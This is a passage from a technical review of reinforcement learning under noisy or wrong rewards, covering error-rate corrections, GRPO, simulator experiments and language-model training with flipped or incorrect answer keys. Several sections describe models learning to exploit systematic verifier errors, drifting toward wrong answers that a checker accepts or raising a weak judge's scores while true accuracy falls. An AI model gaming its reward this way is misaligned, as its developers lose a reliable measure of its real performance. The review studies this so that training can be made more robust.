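With 20 per cent false positives and 30 per cent false negatives, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 1.6 and a rejected one gets −0.4. A right answer then averages $0.7 \times 1.6 - 0.3 \times 0.4 = 1$, and a wrong one averages $0.2 \times 1.6 - 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0$. The formula also works when the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, because $J$ is then negative and dividing by it corrects the reversed ranking. It fails only when $J = 0$. Wang and colleagues used this correction to prove that Q-learning converges, and extended it to rewards with more than two levels by inverting the confusion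 matrix.

The correction makes the rewards more variable. The corrected reward has variance $\rho^-(1-\rho^-)/J^2$ for a right answer and $\rho^+(1-\rho^+)/J^2$ for a wrong one, which are 0.84 and 0.64 in the example. With a false positive rate of 40 per cent and a false negative rate of 50 per cent, $J$ is 0.1 and the corrected reward for a right answer has a standard deviation of 5, although the true reward is always 1.

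This variance explains the factor of $1/J^2$ in Wang and colleagues' sample bound, since the average of $N$ corrected rewards has a variance proportional to $1/(J^2N)$. At $J = 0.5$ the factor is four. The J law gives only a factor of two at the midpoint because it omits sampling noise and counts steps along the average direction.

Standard GRPO cancels the correction if the engineer applies it before group normalisation. Subtracting $\rho^+$ from every reward lowers the group mean by the same amount, and dividing by a positive $J$ scales the differences from the mean and the standard deviation equally. In the group with one accepted wrong answer, the corrected rewards are 1.6 and seven times −0.4. Their mean is −0.15 and their standard deviation is 0.661, so the accepted answer's advantage is $1.75/0.661$, or 2.65, the same as without the correction. If $J$ is negative, the correction reverses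 the sign of every advantage.

El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this by changing the divisor. They take the variance of the corrected rewards, subtract the part that the verifier's errors should have added, and divide by the square root of the remainder, which estimates the standard deviation of the true rewards. In a small group the remainder can be negative, so they impose a minimum.

With Dr. GRPO the correction still has an effect, but it does less than its derivation suggests. Subtracting the group mean cancels the subtraction of $\rho^+$, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. If the error rates are the same for all questions, dividing the step size by $J$ and multiplying the weight of the KL penalty by $J$ gives the same update. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes an earlier correction as effectively a change in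 learning rate. Such a change can restore the training speed and end point lost to noise, but it adds no information about which answers were right. Wang and colleagues reported gains from correction on video games, as El Mansouri and colleagues did on language models.

The correction also requires measuring the error rates on answers already known to be right or wrong. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that estimating $J$ to within 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, takes at most about 3,500 right answers and 3,500 wrong ones when $J$ is 0.5. This bound grows as $1/J^2$, reaching about 88,000 of each at $J = 0.1$. In their experiments, they made the wrong answers by altering numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to working code. A verifier may well catch these planted errors at a different rate from a model's own mistakes, in which case the correction would use the wrong error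 rates.

### The assumption behind the formulas

All these results assume that the verifier's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Programs that check answers rarely satisfy this assumption, because they normally make the same mistake each time they check the same answer.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured the correlation between verifier errors in 24,998 groups of eight answers to maths problems. The correlation within a group was 0.53, so eight verdicts give about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones would. It was close to zero for answers with units attached and 0.69 for answers containing square roots. Some of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between questions, since easy and hard questions can have different error rates even if the errors on each question are independent.

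Results with real test suites only partly fit the J law. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on programming tests that accept too many wrong programs but still have a positive $J$. The law predicts that the share of wrongly accepted programs will fall to zero. The share fell in one of three model families and stayed flat in the other two, even when training ran twice as long. The decline may have been too slow to detect, or the same faulty programs may have kept passing.

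Egashira and colleagues point out that random errors keep the same rates throughout training, while the rates of systematic errors change as the model learns to trigger or avoid them. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are right, and the verifier rejects 30 per cent of those at random. It also accepts all wrong answers of one kind, which make up a fifth of the wrong answers, and rejects the rest. As in the earlier example, the false positive rate is 20 per cent, the false negative rate is 30 per cent and $J$ is 0.5. But wrong answers of the accepted kind always earn 1, while right answers earn 0.7 on average, so the policy with the highest observed reward gives only wrong answers of that kind. Training pushes the model towards this policy, because the average advantage is 1.11 for those wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones.

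If all of the model's remaining mistakes become mistakes of that kind, the false-positive rate rises to 100 per cent and $J$ falls to −0.3, even though the verifier has not changed. Correcting with the original error rates then doubles the wrong answers' advantage, since they receive a reward of 1.6 and right answers average 1.

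## Experiments: noise injected into simulated control tasks and games

Simulators are a good place to test these predictions because they compute the true reward exactly. An experimenter can corrupt the copy of the reward that the agent trains on, then score the agent on the original. If two sets of runs differ only in that corruption, it must have caused any consistent difference in their scores. The weakness is that the experimenter also chooses the errors, and most experiments draw a fresh, independent error at every step, whereas a real sensor or judge tends to repeat its mistakes in similar situations.

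### A network that predicts the reward

Romoff and colleagues used four tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the agent controls the joints of a body. In HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, the body has to run or hop forwards, and in Reacher, an arm has to reach a target. They corrupted the rewards in one of three ways: adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.4, replacing up to 40 per cent of the rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1, or replacing 60 to 95 per cent of them with zero. They trained PPO on each version for a million steps, with ten random seeds.

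Their remedy is a second network that learns to predict the observed reward from the state, the action and the next state. The agent trains on this prediction instead of the observed reward. In a lookup table, the prediction for a given step is the average of the $N$ rewards observed for it so far, which cuts the noise variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/N$. A simulated robot almost never repeats exactly the same step, but a network can average over similar ones.

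The predictor needs the right inputs. Reacher's reward includes a penalty for motor effort, so a predictor given only the state assigns the same reward to every action in that state. With this predictor, PPO scored −99.9 even when the rewards were clean, which is worse than the −43.1 for random actions. It scored −7.1 when the predictor also received the action and the next state. The predictor was meant to reduce zero-mean noise, but here it introduced a systematic error. Predictions are also unreliable early in the predictor's training. Some runs diverged completely, so Romoff and colleagues blended the predictions with the observed rewards for about the first fifth of training.

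At the highest level of Gaussian noise, the reward predictor improved performance by an average of about 176 per cent over the better of two baselines, plain PPO and a version whose value network also predicts rewards. With no noise, it reduced performance by about 8 per cent because its errors replaced correct rewards.

### What a gain of 494 per cent means

Romoff and colleagues divided each improvement by the difference between the baseline's score and the score from random actions. The table gives the scores used to calculate the average of 176 per cent, for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4.

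| Task | Random actions | Best baseline, clean rewards | Best baseline, noisy rewards | Reward predictor, noisy rewards | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −272 | 1,463 | −131 | 563 | 494% |
| Walker2d | 2 | 2,672 | 400 | 1,000 | 151% |
| Hopper | 17 | 1,992 | 1,188 | 1,580 | 33% |
| Reacher | −43.1 | −6.4 | −29.1 | −25.7 | 25% |

On HalfCheetah, the predictor scored 694 points higher than the baseline, which had beaten random actions by only 141. The predictor's gain was nearly five times the baseline's, mainly because the baseline had learned almost nothing. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between random actions and training on clean rewards each method closed. On HalfCheetah, the baseline closed 8 per cent of the gap and the predictor 48 per cent. Averaged over the four tasks, the baseline closed 30 per cent and the predictor 53 per cent, a smaller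 but still substantial improvement.

The largest gain in the MuJoCo experiments, 2,044 per cent, comes from HalfCheetah with 40 per cent of the rewards replaced. The best baseline there scored −305, 33 points worse than random actions. The formula for the gain divides by this 33-point difference, so the gain would have been infinite if the baseline had exactly matched random actions.

Romoff and colleagues also tested Atari games, using a different actor-critic algorithm and three seeds per game. On Breakout, the predictor raised the score from 11 to 210 at the highest noise level, compared with 275 for clean training. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, it raised the score from −20.4 to −15.1 at the second-highest level, which is still a heavy defeat. The reported percentage gains for the two games are similar, at 2,153 and 1,883 per cent.

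The Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.4, was also large relative to the rewards. When Romoff and colleagues replaced 95 per cent of HalfCheetah's rewards with zero, the mean squared error was only about 0.004, which implies a typical reward of about 0.065. The training software had presumably scaled the rewards down, since a good run earns about 1.5 per step. The noise was therefore about six times the typical reward on HalfCheetah but less than three times on Hopper, which may explain why it did more damage on HalfCheetah.

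Missing rewards did less damage. Plain PPO still scored 1,239 on HalfCheetah when zeros replaced 90 per cent of the rewards, a change that only rescales the average reward. The predictor gave no clear average benefit until at least 90 per cent of the rewards were missing.

More recent experiments show that the damage depends on the kind of error as well as the task. *Reward Inflation* (2026) added Gaussian noise to the rewards, observations and actions of four MuJoCo tasks, and soft actor-critic (SAC) scored lower. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), by contrast, agents often did well even when noise had made their reward models much less accurate. HalfCheetah was among the less affected tasks there, although it had been the most affected by Romoff and colleagues' Gaussian noise. One possible reason is that a fixed reward model gives the same step the same reward every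 time, so its errors don't add new random variation to each update.

### Other ways to reduce the scatter

A predictor can also estimate how noisy the rewards are. Suzuki and Ogata (2021), in *Stable deep reinforcement learning method by predicting uncertainty in rewards*, added a branch to the critic that predicts a variance $\nu$ for each state as well as a value $V$. For an observed reward $r$, the critic minimises

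$$\frac{(V-r)^2}{2\nu} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln \nu$$

Dividing by $\nu$ gives less weight to errors in states where the rewards look noisy. The logarithm stops the network from reducing its loss by predicting a very large variance everywhere.

They tested this on three Atari games with Gaussian noise of variance 0, 0.03 and 0.05, training five times on each. The new critic learned faster than the original at every noise level but reached about the same top score, and its results got worse at the highest level. However, the added noise had the same variance in every state, so there were no quieter states for the critic to weight more heavily. With equal variances, dividing by $\nu$ only changes the step size. The method also learned faster with no added noise, so some of its benefit probably comes from something else.

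A method's gain under noise is hard to interpret without its gain on clean rewards. For example, *A Long N-step Surrogate Stage Reward for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Wu and Si, 2023) replaces each reward with a weighted average of the next 100, in which nearer rewards count for more. If the rewards vary independently and the discount factor is 0.99, this cuts their variance to about 1 per cent of the original. On a task in which a simulated finger turns an object, it raised one algorithm's score from 303 to 934 with 1 per cent noise, and from 302 to 943 with no noise. The averaging probably helped mostly by spreading rare rewards back over the steps that led to them.

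### Flipped rewards

Wang and colleagues tested their correction for known error rates, which works on average, on errors that don't average to zero. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 point per step for up to 200 steps. When they changed 30 per cent of these rewards to −1, the average reward fell to 0.4 per step, so the agent still gained by keeping the pole up. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, scored 144. When they changed 70 per cent, the average fell to −0.4, so the agent could get the most reward by letting the pole fall as soon as possible, and SARSA scored 12.6.

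Averaging the reward readings, which Romoff and colleagues recommend for zero-mean noise, can't fix an average that has the wrong sign. With 70 per cent of the rewards flipped, SARSA scored 13.2 with averaging alone, 174 with the correction alone and 179 with both.

Wang and colleagues estimated the error rates by majority vote so that they could use the correction without knowing them in advance. For each pair of state and action, the program stores the observed rewards, treats the most common one as the true reward, and counts how often the others differ from it. With 15 observed rewards and a 30 per cent error rate, the majority is wrong about 5 per cent of the time. The vote requires repeated visits to the same state, so they divided CartPole's continuous states into 80 groups. In Atari games, where the state is an image, they treated 32 neighbouring frames as a single state. They also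 assumed that the true reward for each pair is fixed, because a vote can't separate errors from randomness in the true reward.

A majority vote should fail when most readings are wrong. With 70 per cent of CartPole's rewards flipped, the vote would almost always return −1, so voting alone can't explain why the agents that used estimated error rates did so well there.

On five Atari games, PPO corrected using estimated error rates had an average score 84.6 per cent higher than uncorrected PPO at 10 per cent noise, and 80.8 per cent higher at 30 per cent. These figures compare scores averaged across all five games, so games with large scores dominate them. Carnival alone accounts for about 70 per cent of the improvement at 30 per cent noise.

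| Game (30% noise) | PPO, uncorrected | PPO, estimated error rates | PPO, known error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 538 | 1,543 | 1,669 |
| Carnival | 920 | 4,094 | 4,220 |
| Phoenix | 2,600 | 2,589 | 4,172 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,110 | 1,591 | 1,470 |
| Seaquest | 409 | 262 | 728 |

With estimated rates, the correction had no effect on the score in Phoenix and lowered it in Seaquest. With known rates, it helped in all five games, which suggests that the voting caused the two failures. But with only three runs per setting, some of the differences could be due to chance.

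Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, compared both remedies with a new one. They point out that Romoff and colleagues' predictor works only if the noise leaves the best policy unchanged, while Wang and colleagues' correction needs a limited number of reward levels. Their network divides the range of rewards into intervals, predicts how likely a reading is to fall in each, and then shifts the reading into the most likely interval.

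This amounts to using the most common reading instead of the average. Suppose an action is worth 1, but the sensor reads −10 on 40 per cent of tries. The average reading is −3.4, which makes the action look worse than one worth 0, but the most common reading is still 1. Chen and colleagues' method came within 5 per cent of the best score in 44 of 48 settings, while the best earlier method did so in 11. The method fails if the most common reading is wrong, as when a sensor misreads the same situation every time.

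### When noise seems to help

In some CartPole runs with slight noise, agents trained on corrected rewards learned faster than agents trained on the true rewards. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the leftover randomness made the agents explore more.

*Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately added zero-mean Gaussian noise to correct rewards and gradually reduced it during training. In one example, an agent in a maze earns a reward only in the far corner. Until it gets there, every reward is zero, so its Q-learning estimates don't change and it repeats the same moves. Adding noise keeps changing which action has the highest estimate, so the agent tries more routes. PPO and SAC both learned faster with the added noise on a range of simulated robot tasks, including some with frequent rewards.

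Ma and colleagues prove that the noise makes behaviour more varied, which does not necessarily make it better. Their schedule also matters, because the noise can fade once the agent has found behaviour worth repeating. A faulty sensor, by contrast, stays noisy, and PPO did worse under permanent noise in Romoff and colleagues' experiments.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. On many data sets the agents still performed well, and a few did better than agents trained on the true rewards.

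Offline algorithms are usually *pessimistic*, meaning they assign low values to actions and states missing from the data. This discourages the agent from straying outside the data, whatever the rewards are. In the Hopper recordings, an episode ends when the robot falls, and longer episodes generally have higher scores. An agent that tries to stay within the data for as long as possible therefore learns to stay upright, even if every reward is zero.

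The effect disappears when staying within the data gives an agent little guidance on how to do the task. Every recorded HalfCheetah episode, for example, lasts 1,000 steps, however well the robot runs. On most HalfCheetah data sets, agents trained with wrong rewards did no better than a policy that copied the recorded behaviour. Wrong rewards also did more harm on Hopper and Walker2d when the recordings came from many different policies, because agents could stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad. More varied data, which researchers usually prefer, can therefore make an agent depend more on correct rewards. Data from near-optimal policies made agents depend less on them, because it contained only good behaviour.

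These results are consistent with Everitt and colleagues' theorems, because the agents in those theorems could enter the corrupt state and stay there, whereas an offline agent is unlikely to exploit an error that its data don't contain. The recordings supplied the information that the rewards lacked. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that the same bias could also prevent correct rewards from producing the right behaviour. They recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as a control. If an offline agent scores equally well with wrong rewards, its score on noisy rewards is not evidence that the algorithm can handle noise.

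### Errors that depend on what the judge sees

Experiments with preference-based training come closer to the errors real judges make. A teacher watches pairs of short clips and says which is better, a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the model's scores. Experiments usually flip a random share of the choices, but *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) made the chance of a flip depend on the clips.

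Li, Kethireddy and Das tested RIME, a method that looks for wrong labels by comparing each label with the reward model's prediction. Suppose the model gives one clip in a pair a 95 per cent chance of being better. A label that agrees has a loss of $-\ln 0.95$, or 0.05, and one that disagrees has a loss of $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.0, so a flipped label is easy to detect. If the model gives the clip only a 52 per cent chance, the losses are 0.65 and 0.73, and RIME can barely distinguish a flipped label from a correct one. They therefore flipped the labels of the pairs that the model found hardest to separate. The table compares the agents' average scores under these flips with their scores under random flips.

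| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah, random pairs | HalfCheetah, close pairs | Walker, random pairs | Walker, close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 652 | 550 | 848 | 918 |
| 20% | 555 | 455 | 633 | 674 |
| 30% | 473 | 182 | 363 | 498 |
| 40% | 309 | 2 | 120 | 113 |

On HalfCheetah the targeted flips did much more damage than random ones, and at 40 per cent the agent learned nothing. On Walker they were mostly no worse than random flips. Some error patterns were easier to handle than random flips. For example, the agents often did better when the errors depended on how much force the robot used, perhaps because RIME could learn where the errors occurred.

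Across three tasks and eight error patterns, structured errors gave lower scores than random ones in 83 per cent of comparisons when 10 per cent of the labels were flipped, and in 46 to 75 per cent when more were flipped. Scores varied widely across the five runs in each setting. For one of the patterns, Li, Kethireddy and Das tried several versions and reported the one they considered best at each noise level, which may exaggerate its effect.

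RIME was also compared with three methods that do not try to remove noise. It came first in 6 per cent of cases on HalfCheetah, 37 per cent on Walker and 44 per cent on a four-legged robot. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first 25 per cent of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result is strong evidence that removing noise can hurt performance.

In a final experiment, the teacher was a vision-language model, which can compare images and answer in text. The smallest model chose wrongly in 46 per cent of CartPole comparisons, yet its agent scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. A larger model was wrong only 7 per cent of the time, but its agent scored −158, worse than the −22 with random errors at the same rate. The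 larger models had only one run each, so the reversal may be due to chance. In a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, even the largest model chose wrongly about 30 per cent of the time, and none of the agents learned to get the ball in.

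## Experiments: random flips and wrong labels in language-model training

Some researchers report that RLVR still works on language models when 30 or 40 per cent of the verdicts are wrong, while others call noisy data destructive. They disagree mostly because they tested different kinds of error. The first group reversed verdicts at random, and the second used answer keys that repeated the same mistake each time a question came up.

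### Reversing the verdicts on whole questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem, and a program checked them against the answer key. The researchers then reversed all four verdicts together with a fixed probability, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on two harder sets.

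Before training, the model scored about 5 per cent on MATH-500. Its score peaked at 75.85 per cent with correct verdicts and at 72.02 per cent when the verdicts on 40 per cent of questions were reversed. With 50 per cent reversed, the verdicts contained no information and training collapsed. A smaller Qwen model also tolerated 40 per cent reversed verdicts, though it learned more slowly.

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, fell to zero at 30 per cent, where $J$ is still 0.4 and the J law predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning. PPO may also have contributed because, unlike GRPO, it doesn't compare answers to the same question. If all four answers are wrong, a reversal gives all four a reward of 1, well above the value estimate, so PPO reinforces them all. These updates cancel on average, but a model that rarely answers correctly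 gets little else to learn from.

Much of the 67-point rise didn't depend on the verdicts, so the loss of 3.8 points should be compared with a smaller gain. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and rewarded the model with a fortieth of a point for each of 40 phrases such as "first, I need to". Its score reached 70.21 per cent, then declined as its reasoning grew too long to finish. If 70 per cent is roughly what this model can reach without learning which answers are right, correct verdicts add only about 5.6 points, and reversing 40 per cent of them removes two-thirds of that. All these figures are uncertain by a few points, since a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points and Lv and colleagues report no repeated runs.

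They interpret the same results more optimistically. They argue that rewarding a wrong answer does little harm because it often contains useful reasoning, and that the model had already learned most of what it needed in *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict text.

Training tolerated less reward noise on open-ended requests, where a learned reward model replaced the answer key. Lv and colleagues trained reward models that agreed with human preferences 85, 75 and 65 per cent of the time, then used each to train a language model. When GPT-4o compared the language models' responses to 200 requests, the one trained with the most accurate reward model won 4 percentage points more comparisons than it lost against the 75 per cent version, but 25 points more against the 65 per cent version. The least accurate reward model's scores also varied much less, so the experiment can't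 separate the effects of accuracy and score variation.

Plesner and colleagues provide better evidence on random flips because they repeated their runs. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's reward was the share of three unit tests it passed. With a fixed probability, they flipped every test result for all 16 programs. They then scored the trained models on 90 other problems with correct test results. Each score in the table is an average of two checks late in training, across six random seeds for the 10 per cent row and four for each of the other rows.

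| Groups inverted | Mean score | Change from clean (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

With up to 30 per cent noise, the estimated loss is 2 points or less, but the intervals extend to losses of about 4 points. These intervals cover only variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, so the uncertainty about new problems is larger.

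The sudden drop at 40 per cent fits the theory. At an inversion rate of $p$, the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the clean one, while individual advantages keep their size. The squared average divided by the variance that the inversions add is

$$\frac{(1-2p)^2}{4p(1-p)}$$

The ratio of signal to this noise is 0.56 at 20 per cent, 0.19 at 30 per cent and 0.04 at 40 per cent, so it falls by a factor of more than four between 30 and 40 per cent.

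Two features of the experiment made the noise easier to tolerate. First, the experimenters drew the inversions afresh each time a problem came up, and each problem came up about 33 times over 260 steps of 48 problems. With 20 per cent noise, the rewards were correct on about 27 of those occasions. Second, the model lost a quarter of a point whenever its answer contained no code block, and this penalty was never inverted. The model could therefore learn to finish its answers properly even at 50 per cent noise, and the best scores in those runs averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. Plesner and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement in the other runs came from formatting rather than better programming.

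Another experiment used multiple-choice science questions, with one run per setting. The best score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean training and to 0.603 with 30 per cent of groups inverted. Since clean training gained only 0.06, there was little improvement for noise to remove.

### Flips within a group

Lv and colleagues reversed whole questions because they considered flips of individual answers too mild. If only some of the right answers to a question go unrewarded, they argued, the rewards become sparser and training slows down, but the final result hardly changes. Plesner and colleagues found the opposite for GRPO. They compared four patterns of noise, all at a rate of 10 per cent, and recorded these best scores during training:

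| Test results that flip together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests, for all 16 programs | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for all 16 programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests, for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips shared by the whole group lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while flips that differed between programs lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, but the pattern was the same for both models.

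This fits the theory of GRPO. Inverting the rewards for a whole group of equally bad answers creates no false differences between them, but flipping each reward independently can. If all 16 programs in a group fail and each reward has a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, the group has an 81 per cent chance of containing a false difference.

Real verifiers can make both kinds of error. A wrong answer key affects every answer to a question, whereas a checker that can't parse an unusual format affects only the answers written that way. Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, which lies between the two extremes.

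Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best true score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with a judge of 4 billion. With the smaller judge, the true score then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. There was only one run per judge, but the smaller judge harmed training far more than random flips at 30 per cent. Unlike those flips, a judge's errors can recur whenever the model being trained produces the same kind of program.

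### Answer keys that are wrong

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, on labels that were supposed to be all wrong. The model's MATH-500 score still rose by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 for correct labels. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged this apparent tolerance of wrong labels. They checked 20 of the labels and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases the checking program hadn't recognised that two expressions were equal.

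To remove correct labels from the supposedly wrong ones, Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem. They compared the labels with these lists, first using a symbolic checker and then a language-model judge. They inspected a final sample of 100 labels by hand and found no errors by the judge. They excluded 16.4 per cent of the data and kept 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

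Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on these labels scored lower than the same model trained on correct ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on problems from the AIME competition and 8.5 on problems from the AMC competition. The AIME figure is based on only 60 problems, but the similar drops on the other two benchmarks make it more credible. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so its remaining gain from training may come mostly from formatting. In runs that mixed right and wrong labels, the gap grew from 1.5 points with 10 per cent of labels wrong to 9.8 with all of them wrong.

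These labels were especially easy to learn because they came from the model's own mistakes. The average reward during training was 149 per cent higher than with correct labels, and the model's outputs became less varied. When Zhu and Kang gave each model several attempts at a problem, the one trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model. Training had reinforced mistakes the model already tended to make, so it was less likely to find the right answer on a later attempt.

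Labels unrelated to the question did even more harm. When Zhu and Kang used random labels, such as a whole number between 1 and 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. They don't establish why, but training may teach the model to guess a whole number even when the question calls for a formula. Only answers in the same form as the random labels can match them. Matches are rare, and an answer that is the only match in its group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.9.

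Their most realistic experiment used human errors in BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with SQL queries that should retrieve the answers. Zhu and Kang checked 600 pairs by hand and corrected 372 (62 per cent). They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on each version. Models trained on the corrected version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher on a separately corrected test set. This is stronger evidence than the maths results because the errors were natural, the models were large and came from several developers, and all five did better with the corrected data.

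### Why the two kinds of error differ

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time, gives the same wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, and gives other wrong answers the rest of the time. The table shows the average reward for each kind of answer over many attempts.

| Reward channel | Right answer | Favourite mistake | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | 1 | 0 | 0 |
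| Correct key, 20% random reversals | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Key that lists the favourite mistake | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under random flips, the right answer still earns the highest average reward, and more training makes this clearer. But if the label for this question is wrong, more training teaches the model the mistake. The verifier then rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so $J$ is −0.5.

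Noise can also average out across questions. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, performance levelled off within 150 steps of 128 questions each, so the model can't have seen most of the 57,000 problems. But sound reasoning earned more reward than unsound reasoning on average across the questions it saw, and reasoning habits carry over from one question to the next. Answer keys built from a model's own mistakes weaken this averaging, because those mistakes may also come from shared reasoning habits.

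A wrong answer key is in one respect milder than a reversed reward, because it rewards only the answers that match it rather than every wrong answer. If none of the answers sampled for a question match the key, they all get 0 and GRPO makes no reward-based update. This may be why reversing the reward on half the questions caused a collapse in Lv and colleagues' experiments, while training with half the labels wrong caused only a moderate drop in performance in Zhu and Kang's.

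The measured drops in performance are closer than the two sides' conclusions suggest. On MATH-500, reversing the rewards for 40 per cent of questions lowered the score of Lv and colleagues' model by 3.8 points, and making 50 per cent of labels wrong lowered that of Zhu and Kang's model by a little over 3. The models and algorithms differ, so the comparison is rough. Part of the dispute is whether to compare such a drop with the total improvement from training or only with the part that depends on correct labels.

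Zhu and Kang also object that random reversals are unrealistic because most RLVR systems use a fixed answer key and checking program. This seems right for mathematics and for code with unit tests. Random reversals are a better model of a judge whose verdict on the same answer varies between readings, though even such a judge can have consistent biases.

### Trials of noise correction

Several researchers have tested the correction formula for known error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues injected random errors at known rates into the rewards for maths and programming tasks. The errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, and correction recovered much of the loss. One small Llama model finished above its score with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the method has a regularising effect, meaning it discourages overfitting to the training problems.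 Corrected rewards can't contain more information about right answers than clean rewards do, so a change in the effective step size or differences between runs could also explain the result.

They then used existing reward models and estimated the error rates from data. Correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. However, they trained without the clipping that GRPO normally includes. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test raised the uncorrected score by about 6 points, nearly as much as the largest gain from correction.

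*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) derives two corrections that allow for different rates of false positives and false negatives. The backward correction makes the reward right on average, and the forward correction adjusts the training signal differently. According to Gupta and Joshi, uncorrected errors in these experiments also harmed performance outside mathematics. One Llama model's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

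Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on data with half the labels wrong and gave it the true error rates, which an engineer would normally have to estimate. They also tested four other variants of GRPO, which alter the advantage, the clipping or the choice of groups to train on. None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all were 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on clean data. On the database questions, models trained with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points behind models trained on the corrected queries. One 120-billion-parameter model did worse with the forward correction than without it.

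The method failed here because the errors depended on the question. If half the keys are right and half are wrong, the average error rates don't describe either half. A correction based on those averages treats every question the same, so it amplifies the training signal from wrong keys as much as from right ones. To do better, a method needs some information about *which* keys are wrong, which Zhu and Kang got by having people check the queries one at a time.

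### Random rewards that raise scores

Shao and colleagues also found that a model can improve when its rewards contain no information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards that did not depend on its answers, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding only the format of the answer raised the score by 13.8 points. The J law predicts aimless drift under random rewards, because $J$ is 0. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

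Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping in GRPO. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.9 and clipping limits each update to a change of 20 per cent, the permitted range is 0.72 to 1.08. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping can limit decreases but not increases. Random increases and decreases then no longer cancel out, and likely words become more likely. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to reason by writing code without running it, which often leads them to the right answer. Random rewards raised the share of answers that used code from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent.

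*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) accepts that clipping favours likely words but argues that the model was recalling memorised answers. If MATH-500 problems were in the pretraining data, the right answers would already be likely, and clipping would make them even more likely. On newly generated calculation problems, which the model can't have memorised, random rewards produced no meaningful improvement.

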